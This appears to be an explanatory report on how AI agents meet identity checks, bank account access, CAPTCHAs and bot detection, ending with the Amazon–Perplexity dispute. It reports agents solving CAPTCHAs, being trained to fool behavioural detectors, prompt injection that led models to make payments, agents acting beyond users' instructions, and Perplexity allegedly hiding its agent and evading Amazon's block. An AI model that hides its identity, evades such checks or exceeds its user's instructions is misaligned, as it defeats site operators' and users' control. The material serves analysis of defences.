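NIST limits the problem by placing bank and phone accounts in its lowest class of evidence and requiring more at higher levels of assurance. Commercial services may be less strict. AU10TIX, another verification vendor, thinks online marketplaces may be entry points for "credential laundering", according to Digital IT News' *AU10TIX Report Finds AI Identity Fraud Surpassing Forgery*. In credential laundering, a person uses a weakly checked account to help them get accepted elsewhere. Fraudsters can also skip the check by buying bank, fintech and cryptocurrency accounts that have already passed verification, which Check Point says sellers offer on Telegram.

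### Stronger forms of identification

Cryptography can replace some of the judgement needed to inspect a document. Many passports contain a chip that holds the owner's details and photo, digitally signed by the issuing government. A forger who copies the passport's appearance still cannot create a valid signature without the government's secret key. NIST requires this kind of protection for its strongest class of evidence, and also requires the issuer to have confirmed the holder's physical existence. Reading the chip makes document capture more reliable, but the firm still needs face and liveness checks to establish that the applicant is the passport's owner.

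Government digital identity wallets apply the same idea to credentials on a phone. The holder presents a signed credential, such as a mobile driver's license, instead of photographing a card. NIST added user-controlled wallets to its guidelines in the 2025 revision, and the European Union has its own wallet program. A customer with a wallet could identify themselves quickly and let an agent handle the rest of an application.

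A wallet is only as reliable as the process for issuing it. If someone could get past a weak selfie check and obtain a wallet under an invented identity, other firms would trust that fake identity more than a photographed document. ETSI revised its identity-proofing standard in connection with the EU wallet, and the revised version requires injection testing.

Meeting applicants in person is harder to get around. NIST's highest level of identity assurance requires a trained employee to meet the applicant at a site the identity service controls and collect a biometric, such as a fingerprint. The applicant cannot feed video into a camera they do not control, and an AI agent cannot attend in person. But firms adopted remote checks largely to spare customers the visit. In-person checks also cost more and exclude people who cannot easily travel, so firms are more likely to reserve them for high-risk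 cases than to require them for every small account.

Monitoring gives the firm another chance to catch a fake identity after it opens the account. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) recommends comparing identity signals across channels and regularly stress-testing the checks. NIST requires identity services to tell the firms that rely on them about suspected fraud, which could keep a discovered fake from working elsewhere. Monitoring is less likely to catch an invented customer who pays on time and does nothing unusual.

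### Whether an agent can pass alone

There appears to be no public evidence that an agent has passed a full remote identity check, including the live video, without human help. The known cases involve criminals using AI. Someone ran OnlyFake, and its customers decided where to use the fake documents it sold. In a real-time face swap, a living person also hears the instructions and makes the movements.

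Check Point's assessment supports this distinction. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it’s doing the break-in* (2026) reports Check Point's finding that nearly every stage of AI identity fraud has appeared in real attacks or on criminal markets. The one notable exception is autonomous, interactive video, which an agent would need to pass convincingly as a person while answering an examiner's questions or following unexpected instructions. Check Point has a commercial interest in emphasising threats, which makes its failure to find this one more credible.

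It is weaker evidence about what agents could do if someone built the right tools. RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself, found that models struggled with identity checks, but those models are now old. Agents can already complete application forms, and software can generate the documents and faces. Combining these abilities in a live session is still difficult, but nothing suggests that it will remain so. Firms that ask only for a photographed document don't require a live session, and RIVR's results give little reason for confidence in their checks.

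An agent may not need to fabricate a face or document. A person paid to lend their identity could supply a genuine passport and take the selfie themselves. The document, face and liveness checks would all correctly pass that person, and the agent could still use the account afterwards.

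## Customers' agents inside existing bank accounts

An agent doesn't need to open a bank account if a customer lets it log in to hers with her username and password. In October 2026 several large US banks announced that they would not accept this, and press reports suggested customers were already doing it.

### The reports of October 2026

The dispute followed Meta's launch in September of Muse, a personal AI assistant that can connect to a user's bank account. On October 13, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not give outside agents access. "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them," he said, according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*.

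Other firms announced limits within days. Then, on October 22, the Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that large US banks had detected third-party agents operating inside customer accounts. The customers had generally given these agents permission and a password, although most banks require people to log in themselves. Mills's sources also said that some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions.

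Hunton describes most of the banks' positions, as does The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*, which relays a Financial Times report.

| Firm | Policy on outside agents | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No logins with a customer's password; read-only data through firms such as Plaid | Dimon and a spokeswoman |
| Citigroup | No logins or transactions; limited read-only data | The bank, in a statement |
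| Bank of America | Limited access to deposits until it is clear who is liable | The bank, in a CNBC interview |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents; developing read-only connections | Its chief executive |
| Wells Fargo | Allows agents at the customer's own risk | Its published terms |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks agents from its platforms | Unnamed sources |

The evidence for these policies is much better than the evidence about what the agents did. The latter comes almost entirely from people Mills did not name. Two unnamed people confirmed to Reuters that banks were blocking agents, but the claim that agents exceeded their instructions came from Axios, as IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out. Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

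Mills herself gave a milder account in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, saying the agents were not hacking or draining accounts and were largely following their users' instructions. In one example of unapproved behaviour, an agent called a bank with a complaint without consulting the account holder. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* says there are no confirmed reports of customers losing money.

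A bank would probably also find it hard to be sure that an agent had exceeded its instructions. One executive told Mills that the bank struggles to tell whether a customer has authorised an agent at all. Such a bank may notice that software started a transfer, but it would have to ask the customer whether she wanted it.

Only Schwab gave a figure for how often it blocks agents. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said it does so 10 to 20 times a week, according to Hunton, but IBTimes UK quotes him as saying "tens and twenties", which could mean somewhat more. Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls* reports that Wurster called the number small and thought few people were using agents for their finances yet. The figure excludes any agents that Schwab failed to detect.

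### Logging in with the customer's password

In the simplest arrangement, the customer gives the agent her username and password, along with any one-time code the bank sends her. The agent uses them to log in to the bank's website and can then do whatever she could do online, such as add a payee or send money. The bank's records show her as the person who did it.

Bot detection can flag an agent even if it has the right password. Schwab catches some of these agents, and a banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block such transactions. Hunton's description of the agent as indistinguishable from the customer to the bank's systems therefore seems too strong. There are no public figures on how many agents get past detection.

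A bank that detects an agent may not be able to tell whose it is. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* cites a survey by Darwinium, a fraud-prevention vendor, in which 52 percent of banks could not distinguish good agent traffic from bad. The average across industries was about 40 percent. Such a bank has to block every agent it detects or risk letting in one that works for a thief.

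The bank's controls are also crude. The bank can end the session or lock the account, and the customer can change her password, but each of these steps stops the agent from doing things she wanted, such as checking her balance. The bank may ask for extra confirmation before a payment, but that helps only if the agent cannot get the confirmation code too.

### Sharing data through an intermediary

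Like many financial apps, Muse gets its data through an intermediary such as Plaid. In one of the two methods described in Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026), the customer gives Plaid her bank password, which leaves the bank with most of the problems of a shared password.

In the other, she logs in through the bank's own portal and agrees to share certain information. The bank then gives Plaid a digital token for retrieving it, and the agent gets her balances and transactions from Plaid without handling her password.

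The bank can now see that the request comes from Plaid, restrict it to reading data, and cancel the token without affecting the customer's own login. The bank may not know which agent is using the data, and it cannot control what happens to the data afterwards, so an agent could still leak the customer's financial records.

JPMorgan and Citigroup still allow this access. An agent can tell a JPMorgan customer that her savings would earn more elsewhere, but it cannot move the money or pay a bill for her.

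### Permission for named actions

A bank could also give each agent its own permission. The customer would log in and choose what the agent may do, for example pay her electricity company up to $200 a month. The agent would identify itself with each request, and the bank would refuse anything outside the permission. The bank could record the agent's actions separately from the customer's, and either the bank or the customer could cancel the permission without changing her password. Card networks are developing similar limits for purchases.

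Schwab is building limited access for customers' agents, which will be able to look up balances and do research but not move money. They will connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools. IBTimes UK notes that the limit comes from Schwab's own permissions, because the protocol does not make a connection read-only. Robinhood, another brokerage, lets agents do more. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, its agent accounts keep the agent's funds separate, set limits and include a kill switch, but the customer bears the risk.

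An agent limited to paying bills can still pay a fraudulent one. Criminals can hide instructions in content that an agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. Researchers at the security firm Zscaler manipulated four of 26 AI models into making payments in controlled tests, according to Callsign's *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it*. Callsign sells fraud detection, and the tests did not measure how often such attacks succeed in practice. A spending limit would cap the loss from a successful attack, whereas an agent with the full password could send everything in the account.

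### Who pays for an unwanted transfer

Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* warns that customers are very unlikely to get their money back if an agent does something wrong, because they chose to give it access. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, cover most electronic transfers from US consumer accounts. They support the warning when the agent makes a mistake, but less so when a criminal is involved.

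Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if somebody other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But if the consumer "furnished" the means of access, such as a card or password, to that person, the person's transfers count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank that they no longer are. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable even if the person, such as a family member or co-worker, goes beyond what the consumer allowed.

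If a customer gives an agent her password and asks it to pay an $80 bill, and it sends $800, she probably bears the loss, at least as far as the bank is concerned. Regulation E defines a "person" to include organisations but does not mention software. If she is treated as having given her password to the company that runs the agent, the transfer probably falls under the exception for people the customer gave access to, and so does not count as unauthorised. If the agent is treated as her tool, she made the transfer herself, so it was not unauthorised either.

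Once a customer tells the bank to stop accepting her agent's transfers, any transfer the agent makes after that is unauthorised, even if it still has her password. Hunton therefore advises banks to make sure they can act on such a notice, for instance by having staff record the agent's name and reset the customer's credentials.

The customer is also better protected if a criminal's fake agent tricks her into revealing her password, because the commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised when the person who made it obtained access by fraud. If a thief stole her password from an honest AI company, she would have a good argument that the transfer was unauthorised, since she never gave the thief the password. Her protection against prompt injection is less certain. The criminal supplies the instruction, but the agent she authorised makes the transfer using access she gave it.

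If the transfer is unauthorised, her loss is normally limited to $50 if she reports a stolen password within two business days of learning of the theft, and $500 if she reports it later. She can lose more if she lets unauthorised transfers continue more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing one. Carelessness does not raise these limits, and the bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

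Banks have been trying to settle the matter by contract. In November Citigroup, PNC and Citizens followed Wells Fargo and Chase in treating an agent's transfers as the customer's own. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citigroup's customers will be responsible even if somebody hacks the agent. But the Act forbids agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it, so a bank cannot make a transfer made with a stolen password authorised just by calling it authorised. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that banks' warnings do not automatically override federal protections. The new terms will probably matter most where the law is unclear, as with prompt injection. Hill's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (2026) reports that financial-services lawyers expect such disputes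 to test the limits of consumer-protection law.

Britain gives fraud victims more protection. Since October 2024, its banks have had to reimburse people up to £85,000 when criminals trick them into sending a payment, as Callsign explains. This rule would not help a customer whose agent paid the right company too much.

### What open-banking law requires

Open banking lets customers share their account data, and sometimes payment access, with other firms. In the United States, the main provision is section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which gives consumers a right to their financial data. The Act defines "consumer" to include an agent or representative acting for an individual, but Congress wrote that definition before AI agents existed.

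In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule requiring banks to share a customer's data, free of charge, with third parties authorised by the customer. An AI company could have applied for access on a customer's behalf. The rule covered information, including the account details needed to set up a payment, but did not give anyone the right to log in and operate the account. Even if the rule had taken effect, JPMorgan could still have stopped Muse from paying bills through the bank's website.

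The CFPB's rule did not take effect. Bank trade groups sued the day the CFPB issued it, and a federal court in Kentucky blocked enforcement, so the first compliance date, in April 2026, passed without banks having to comply. The CFPB is now rewriting the rule and sent a proposal for White House review in August. According to Hunton, it is still unsettled who may represent a consumer, whether banks may charge for data, and how to balance consumer choice against security.

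The CFPB wants to lift the ban on data-access fees, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). Fees would give banks a reason to admit agents through an official channel, but could make it expensive for small firms to compete. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reports that experts expect either banks or fintech firms to sue, depending on how the CFPB designs the fees.

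European law gives customers more control over payments. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the matching British regulations, a bank must let a licensed firm read account data and start payments if the customer consents. An AI company would need a licence or a licensed partner, so there would be an identifiable firm to hold responsible. The customer normally has to confirm each payment, which limits what an agent can do alone. Britain has a partial exception called variable recurring payments, in which the customer approves limits once and can cancel at any time. Britain's competition authority required the nine largest banks to offer this for transfers between a customer's own accounts.

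### Safety, deposits and competition

US banks have a commercial reason to resist that kind of transfer. Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, warned that AI assistants could move household cash from checking accounts, which pay about 0.1 percent on average, to accounts paying 3.3 to 5 percent. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3 percent on those deposits would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings, according to The Paypers.

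That is an upper-end estimate, since many customers would leave their money where it is. But depositors would gain what the banks lost, which is the strongest argument for letting agents in. Slok worries that a rapid outflow could also affect borrowers, because banks use these cheap deposits to fund loans.

Banks also have real safety concerns. A bank that accepts shared passwords cannot limit what an agent does, and it may have to refund some of the resulting fraud. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wants banks to support agents that users have authorised and objects to treating them like hackers. But he also told banks to be careful about letting agents act with a customer's full credentials, according to CBS News.

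A bank could have either motive for blocking transfers while allowing read-only access. Stronger evidence would come from a bank that had a secure way to limit an agent's payments and still refused to let customers' agents move savings to a competitor. Bank of America says it will keep its restrictions while it works out who is liable, and several banks are building their own agents. A bank's own agent may be safer, but the bank has little reason to make it good at finding higher interest rates elsewhere.

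Meta says it is developing a protocol called Poppy for notifying companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. If banks can verify these notices, they could help banks distinguish customers' agents from other software. Banks would still have to decide whether to let those agents move money.

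## CAPTCHAs and bot detection

Banks that want to keep out customers' agents rely on bot detection to identify them. Shops, ticket sellers and social networks use the same technology, but unlike banks, they usually have no legal duty to know who their customers are. On many of these sites, bot detection is the main obstacle to agents.

The CAPTCHA is the best-known part of bot detection. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University coined the name in 2000 as an acronym for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Early versions showed distorted words that computers of the time could not read. In newer ones, visitors have to pick out images, drag pieces into place or rotate objects.

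### What happens at a protected page

Suppose a visitor opens a ticket seller's sign-up page. The bot-detection service first checks the network address that sent the request. A home broadband address usually counts in the visitor's favour, but an address in a data centre counts against them, as does one that recently sent spam or thousands of login attempts.

Code on the page then collects details of the browser, such as its version, screen size, language settings and stored cookies. Some of these may contradict each other, for example if the browser is labelled as a phone's but the hardware details are a server's. The code may also find traces of tools used to control a browser automatically.

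While a visitor uses the page, the service can record how the pointer moves, how long each click lasts and how regular the typing is, and it combines these signals into a risk score. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, for example, gives the site a score between 0 and 1, and the site's owner decides what to do with it. Sites typically admit visitors with good scores, give a puzzle to those with doubtful scores and block those with the worst scores.

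Many people therefore never see a puzzle. In Wu, Hu and colleagues' *MirrorCAPTCHA* (2026), an AI agent explored the sign-up and login pages of 10,000 popular websites and found CAPTCHAs on 2,095 of them. The others may have had no protection or used checks the agent could not detect.

Most published tests begin with the puzzle already on the screen, so they cover only part of this process. A real agent might never get a puzzle, or it might solve one and still fail because its IP address or browser looked suspicious.

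### An agent in the customer's own browser

An agent that runs on a server is relatively easy to spot. Its IP address belongs to a cloud provider, its browser has little or no history, and thousands of other agents may have nearly identical setups.

Other agents work inside the browser on the user's own computer. The requests come from her home IP address, and the browser has her cookies, her saved logins and perhaps years of ordinary visits to the same shop. These signals correctly identify her computer, but they don't show whether she or her agent is moving the pointer. A site cannot count on the agent to identify itself, and Amazon has accused Perplexity's Comet browser of failing to do so.

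The remaining option is to analyse behaviour. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five commercial services. FingerprintJS Pro and Cloudflare Turnstile, which rely mainly on device and network signals, did worse against agents in real browsers than the three services that also analyse behaviour. One of those three is Roundtable's own product, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. It is plausible that behavioural analysis helps, though, because an agent in a real browser produces few device signals that would expose it. Roundtable reports that such agents still click too precisely, and that automated typing is often unnaturally even, with no corrections.

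A behavioural detector can appear to work only because the agents and people in an experiment did different tasks. If the agents fill in forms while the people only solve puzzles, the detector may just be flagging anyone who types. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested for this by removing the signals that depended on the task. Detection still worked, using signals such as the timing of clicks and a pointer that jumps straight to its target. The paper attributes these differences between agents and people to the way automation tools generate clicks and movements. If that is right, the detector recognises the tool rather than the AI model, and it could stop working when the tools change.

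### How well agents solve the puzzles

The 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) built 225 puzzles of 20 types for *Open CaptchaWorld*. People solved 93.3 percent. The best agent, using OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40.0 percent, and one using GPT-4o solved 5.7 percent. The agents went through each of the 20 types only once, so o3's 40.0 percent may represent just eight solved puzzles.

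GPT-4o did far better as part of Halligan, software built to solve CAPTCHAs. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* reports that Halligan solved 1,577 of 2,600 puzzles, or 60.7 percent, across 26 types taken from commercial services. Over a quarter of its failures were near misses, such as one wrong letter or a slider a few pixels out of place. Counting those as correct would raise its score to about 71 percent.

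Both tests used copies or imitations of real puzzles. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* instead used Google's live demonstration page for reCAPTCHA v2, the image grid of traffic lights and crosswalks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60 percent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56 percent and GPT-5 in 28 percent. Each trial allowed about five puzzles, so the success rate on a single puzzle was lower.

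Agents improved quickly on these puzzles. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) reports that by early 2026, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could solve every example of one Open CaptchaWorld type and 80 to 90 percent of another. The paper introduces 27 new types in response. People solved 98.8 percent of these new puzzles, and the best agent solved 5.9 percent. But in June, *HLL* (Song, Su et al., 2026) tested eight agents on more conventional puzzles of ten types, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90 percent.

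*TuringSpace*, by Ding, Zhai and colleagues (November 2026), tests the newest models on 125 tasks that require an understanding of three-dimensional space, such as moving a sofa around the corner of a corridor. People solved 94.1 percent of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra 74.1 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 65.3 percent and Gemini 4 Argon 57.9 percent. Kimi K3, the best model whose weights anyone can download, solved 32.0 percent.

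These tasks were harder for AI models than ordinary CAPTCHAs. Nine models also attempted two other sets of puzzles, and all nine failed less often on those. Ding and colleagues consider the existing CAPTCHA benchmarks largely solved. Astra's result therefore suggests that conventional puzzles offer little protection against the best current models, although it does not show how often Astra would get past a live website's checks.

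| Test | Puzzles | Solved by people | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, 2025 | 225, of 20 types | 93.3% | 40.0% (OpenAI o3) |
| Roundtable, live reCAPTCHA v2 | 75 trials | Not tested | 60% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Wu and colleagues, 2026 | 1,000, of 18 types | Not reported | 40.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 519, of 27 new types | 98.8% | 5.9% (GPT-5.2) |
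| Song and colleagues, June 2026 | Ten types | Not reported | 90.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Ding and colleagues, November 2026 | 125 spatial tasks | 94.1% | 74.1% (GPT-6 Astra) |

### Why the scores differ so much

A model that solves 90 percent of one set of puzzles might solve almost none of another, so the table does not show a steady trend. The choice of puzzles explains much of the variation. Liu and colleagues started with a larger pool of designs and kept only those that Gemini 3 Flash solved less than 30 percent of the time and people solved more than 90 percent of the time. Similar models were therefore likely to score low.

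The 5.9 percent is also based on few successes. GPT-5.2's scores on the individual puzzle types are all multiples of 20 percent, which suggests that it attempted five puzzles of each type and solved eight out of 135 in total. Ding and colleagues add that several of the designs depend on animation or timed clicks, which an agent working from still screenshots cannot perceive properly. These puzzles may keep out today's agents but could quickly stop working once agents can watch video.

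Wu and colleagues weighted each type of puzzle by the estimated traffic of the sites that use it, to make the mix realistic. Two kinds of image grid account for 71 percent of the total weight. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 64 percent of the grids with nine images, but 15 percent of those with 16 squares. On the 16-square grids it usually chose most of the right squares, but a mostly correct answer still fails. The weights are approximate, since a busy site may rarely show a puzzle.

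An agent may also know the answer but be unable to enter it. In the same test, agents that relied on a popular browser-control framework scored zero on six of the 18 types because the framework could not drag a slider or click on a particular part of an image. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model solved 57 percent of puzzles that submitted automatically, but almost none that required it to press a submit button.

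Time limits have a similar effect. GPT-5 did badly in Roundtable's test largely because it reasoned for so long that the puzzles expired, and it repeatedly selected and unselected the same squares. People took an average of 31 seconds on the new designs by Liu and colleagues, while models set to reason at length could take 16 to 77 minutes on a single complex puzzle. Ding's team set no time limit. Sites can exploit this slowness for now, but Halligan was already about as fast as people in 2025, taking a median of 4.5 seconds to find an answer and 6.3 seconds to enter it.

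When Song's team surrounded the same puzzles with irrelevant or misleading page content, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 90 to 79 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 74 to 66 percent, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. Making the puzzles harder had a larger effect. On the five types that had a harder version, Opus's average dropped from 98 to 62 percent and Gemini's from 74 to 24 percent.

Websites cannot keep making CAPTCHAs harder, because people have to solve them too. In *Bots Are Better than Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs*, Schneier quotes an abstract that says CAPTCHAs have become increasingly difficult for both bots and people. Liu's team also warns that CAPTCHAs can be a particular burden for people with disabilities.

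Specialised training may be the most important difference for security. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on thousands of puzzles, and its success rate on new examples of the same types rose from 11.4 to 71.7 percent. The three commercial models they tested scored between 49.4 and 69.2 percent, and people scored 94.1 percent. A small model with specialised training also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on Wu's realistic mix, by 49.6 to 40.2 percent. Even on the spatial tasks in *TuringSpace*, training raised a small model's success rate from 1.6 to 33.1 percent.

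A general-purpose model's score on CAPTCHAs may greatly understate what a determined operator could achieve by training a model for the task. Training needs many examples, and a CAPTCHA service has to generate new puzzles constantly so that nobody can memorise the answers. Anyone who can imitate the generator can therefore produce unlimited training examples.

Operators can also have an agent retry after it fails a puzzle. Before its final stage of training, Zhang's model solved 70.5 percent of puzzles at the first attempt and 86.0 percent within five. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved almost all of them within five, so it evidently tended to fail repeatedly on the same puzzles. A website usually gives a new puzzle after a failure, which may help the agent more than retrying the same one. The website can also limit attempts from one address, but that does little to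 stop an agent that needs only one account.

Liu and colleagues argue that a CAPTCHA has failed if software can solve it even half the time. Bot operators can also pay people to solve the puzzles, so better designs alone cannot keep bots out.

### Detecting agents by how they solve the puzzle

Because software may solve a CAPTCHA correctly, a detection service can examine how the visitor reached the answer. Someone dragging a puzzle piece normally moves it along a path, slows down near the end and perhaps corrects a small error. A program might put the piece in the right place without any of those steps.

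Song and colleagues added this kind of check to eight of their ten puzzle types. The agent had to submit the right answer and leave a record of actions consistent with solving the puzzle. The rules covered whether the agent had really interacted with the page, whether its clicks and drags looked plausible, whether it was stuck in a loop of errors, and whether each change to the puzzle was a legal move.

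| Model | Right answer only | Right answer and valid actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |

Opus lost its lead, and every model passed less than half the time. But Song's team reports no results for people under the same rules. Strict rules can cause a large drop by rejecting anything unusual, so without that comparison it is hard to tell how many people would also fail. The agents also had not been specifically trained to produce actions the rules would accept.

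A second experiment, reported in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), included people as well as AI models. It used CogCAPTCHA30, a set of 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology. Ninety-seven people completed the tasks, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed them 50 times. In one task, the player repeatedly chooses among four decks of cards with different risks and rewards. The detector uses patterns such as how often the player stays with a deck after a win or switches after a loss.

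On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's. A classifier given only those scores did little better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.55. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random human and a random agent in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When the classifier was given patterns of behaviour instead, its average AUC rose to 0.88.

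The difference also appeared in two CAPTCHAs with image grids. Agents and people were equally accurate, but they clicked the squares in different orders and moved between rows and columns differently. Roundtable had tested the same three models on Google's live grids, where they succeeded much less often, perhaps because of the time limits and the images that changed after each click.

An AUC of 0.88 is impressive for a task that takes less than a minute, but it is not good enough to control access to a website. If the classifier's scores for people and agents follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that catches 95 percent of agents would also flag about half of all people. Combining several of these psychology tasks should improve accuracy, but few customers would complete them all to buy a ticket. The classifier might be more useful as one input to a larger risk score.

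Three of the paper's four authors work for a company that sells this kind of verification, and the same three ran Roundtable's reCAPTCHA test. They describe their method in enough detail for others to check. But the human sample was small and came from a single recruitment website, so the participants may not behave like a bank's or shop's customers.

### What happens when agents train against the detector

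Rmus and colleagues also tested whether training could make agents behave more like people. They chose three decision-making tasks that could be presented as text and counted how often a classifier labelled an agent's behaviour as human.

| Agent | Runs judged human |
|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial models | At most 20% |
| Centaur, trained on over 10 million human choices | 44% |
| Models trained on people's choices in the same task | 42% |
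| Models also trained to match the patterns the classifier measures | 66% |
| The same models, judged on patterns left out of training | 39% |
| The same models, judged on a different task | 20% |

Copying individual choices helped, but small differences could still build up over a whole run. Training directly on the classifier's patterns worked better, and the largest model passed as human about 90 percent of the time. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers measured something else. On a different task, the trained models did no better than the best ordinary commercial models had on the original tasks.

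In *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, Agrawal, Rmus and Hardy conclude that this kind of test is robust as long as the AI system does not know how it will be evaluated. That condition may be hard to maintain, because a commercial service sells the same detector to many websites and an attacker can study which visits succeed. The attacker needs to behave like a person only in the few ways that the service measures.

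The service can respond by changing its tasks and measurements, and Rmus's team suggests generating new tasks automatically. Frequent changes would make it harder to train agents against the detector. But the service has to learn how people behave on each new task before it can recognise an agent, and keep that knowledge current as agents improve. Psychologists who run experiments online have the same problem. The *CogArena* (2026) benchmark tracks which human patterns agents can reproduce in a browser.

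Training a legitimate agent to behave like a person would make it harder to distinguish from its user, even if its developer only wanted it to use websites better. A site that hopes to welcome customers' agents later has little reason to encourage such training.

### When the detector blocks customers

Even an accurate detector can block a large number of customers. Suppose a shop has a million visitors in a month: 970,000 people, 20,000 malicious bots and 10,000 agents working for customers. Its detector flags 1 percent of the people and 95 percent of the bots and agents, and the shop blocks every flagged visitor. These figures are invented, but they describe a much better detector than the one in the psychology experiment.

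| Visitors | Number | Share flagged | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 970,000 | 1% | 9,700 |
| Malicious bots | 20,000 | 95% | 19,000 |
| Customers' agents | 10,000 | 95% | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 38,200 |

The shop blocks 19,000 of the 20,000 malicious bots. But of the 38,200 visitors it blocks, 19,200 are customers or their agents, which is slightly more than half.

The shop wrongly blocked the two groups of visitors for different reasons. The detector mistook the 9,700 people for software, and they are numerous only because the shop has so many human visitors. A better detector that flagged 0.1 percent of people would reduce their number to 970. The shop would still block the 9,500 agents, because the detector correctly identifies them as software and the shop wrongly treats all software as malicious.

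*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* points out that if a detector has only two labels, human and bot, and labels agents as bots, it cannot treat them differently from other bots. A third label for agents would help, but it would not separate a thief's agent from a customer's. For that, the shop would need information about who sent the agent, which signed credentials are meant to provide.

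With a two-way label, the shop blocks more legitimate visitors as customers adopt agents. If the number of customers' agents rises to 50,000 and everything else stays the same, the shop blocks 47,500 of them. Three-quarters of the visitors it blocks are then customers or their agents.

The shop could give flagged visitors a puzzle instead of blocking them. If people solve it 94 percent of the time and software 70 percent of the time, roughly in line with the recent tests, the number of people turned away in the original example falls from 9,700 to about 580. But 6,650 of the flagged agents and 13,300 of the flagged malicious bots also get in. With the 1,000 bots that the detector missed, which would get in even if the shop blocked every flagged visitor, 14,300 of the 20,000 malicious bots reach the site.

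This assumes that every bot uses a capable AI model, but many are simple programs that a puzzle would stop. Running a capable model also costs money, which may deter a spammer who earns a fraction of a cent from each account.

When a customer's agent meets a CAPTCHA, it can hand the screen back to its user, who can usually solve the puzzle and let the agent continue. The interruption may irritate her, and it defeats part of the purpose of having an agent. An unaccountable agent has no user to ask, so it has to solve the puzzle itself or find somebody else to do so. If it succeeds, the site's operator still doesn't know who is responsible for it.

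## Whether a platform may shut out an agent its user has authorised

Companies can forbid agents in their websites' terms of service and try to detect them. If a customer uses an agent anyway, the company may argue that her permission is not enough, because the agent is also using the company's computers. Amazon made this argument when it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shopped inside customers' Amazon accounts. In August 2026 a federal appeals court found that Perplexity had probably not broken anti-hacking law, but it did not require Amazon to let the agent in.

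### How Comet shopped on Amazon

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. It includes an optional AI agent, which the court called the Assistant. If a customer asks it to find a phone charger on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which analyse them and return instructions for navigating the site. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, her browser communicates with Amazon throughout, and Perplexity's servers never do so directly.

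Requests by Perplexity's Assistant reach Amazon from the customer's own computer. Browsers normally send websites a line of text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the software making the request. Perplexity could have used this string to show when the Assistant was active, and Amazon said it could then have blocked the Assistant. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026) explains that Perplexity decided not to identify the Assistant this way.

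Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. The companies had already clashed over "Buy with Pro", an earlier Perplexity shopping tool. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon says in its complaint that from November 2024 this tool placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed itself.

According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon also alleges in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier against Comet on August 19, 2025, and that Perplexity released a version that evaded it within 24 hours. On October 31, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity to stop (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*), and Amazon sued four days later. If Amazon's account is right, its block lasted no more than a day, which would explain why it wanted a court order.

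### Whose permission counts

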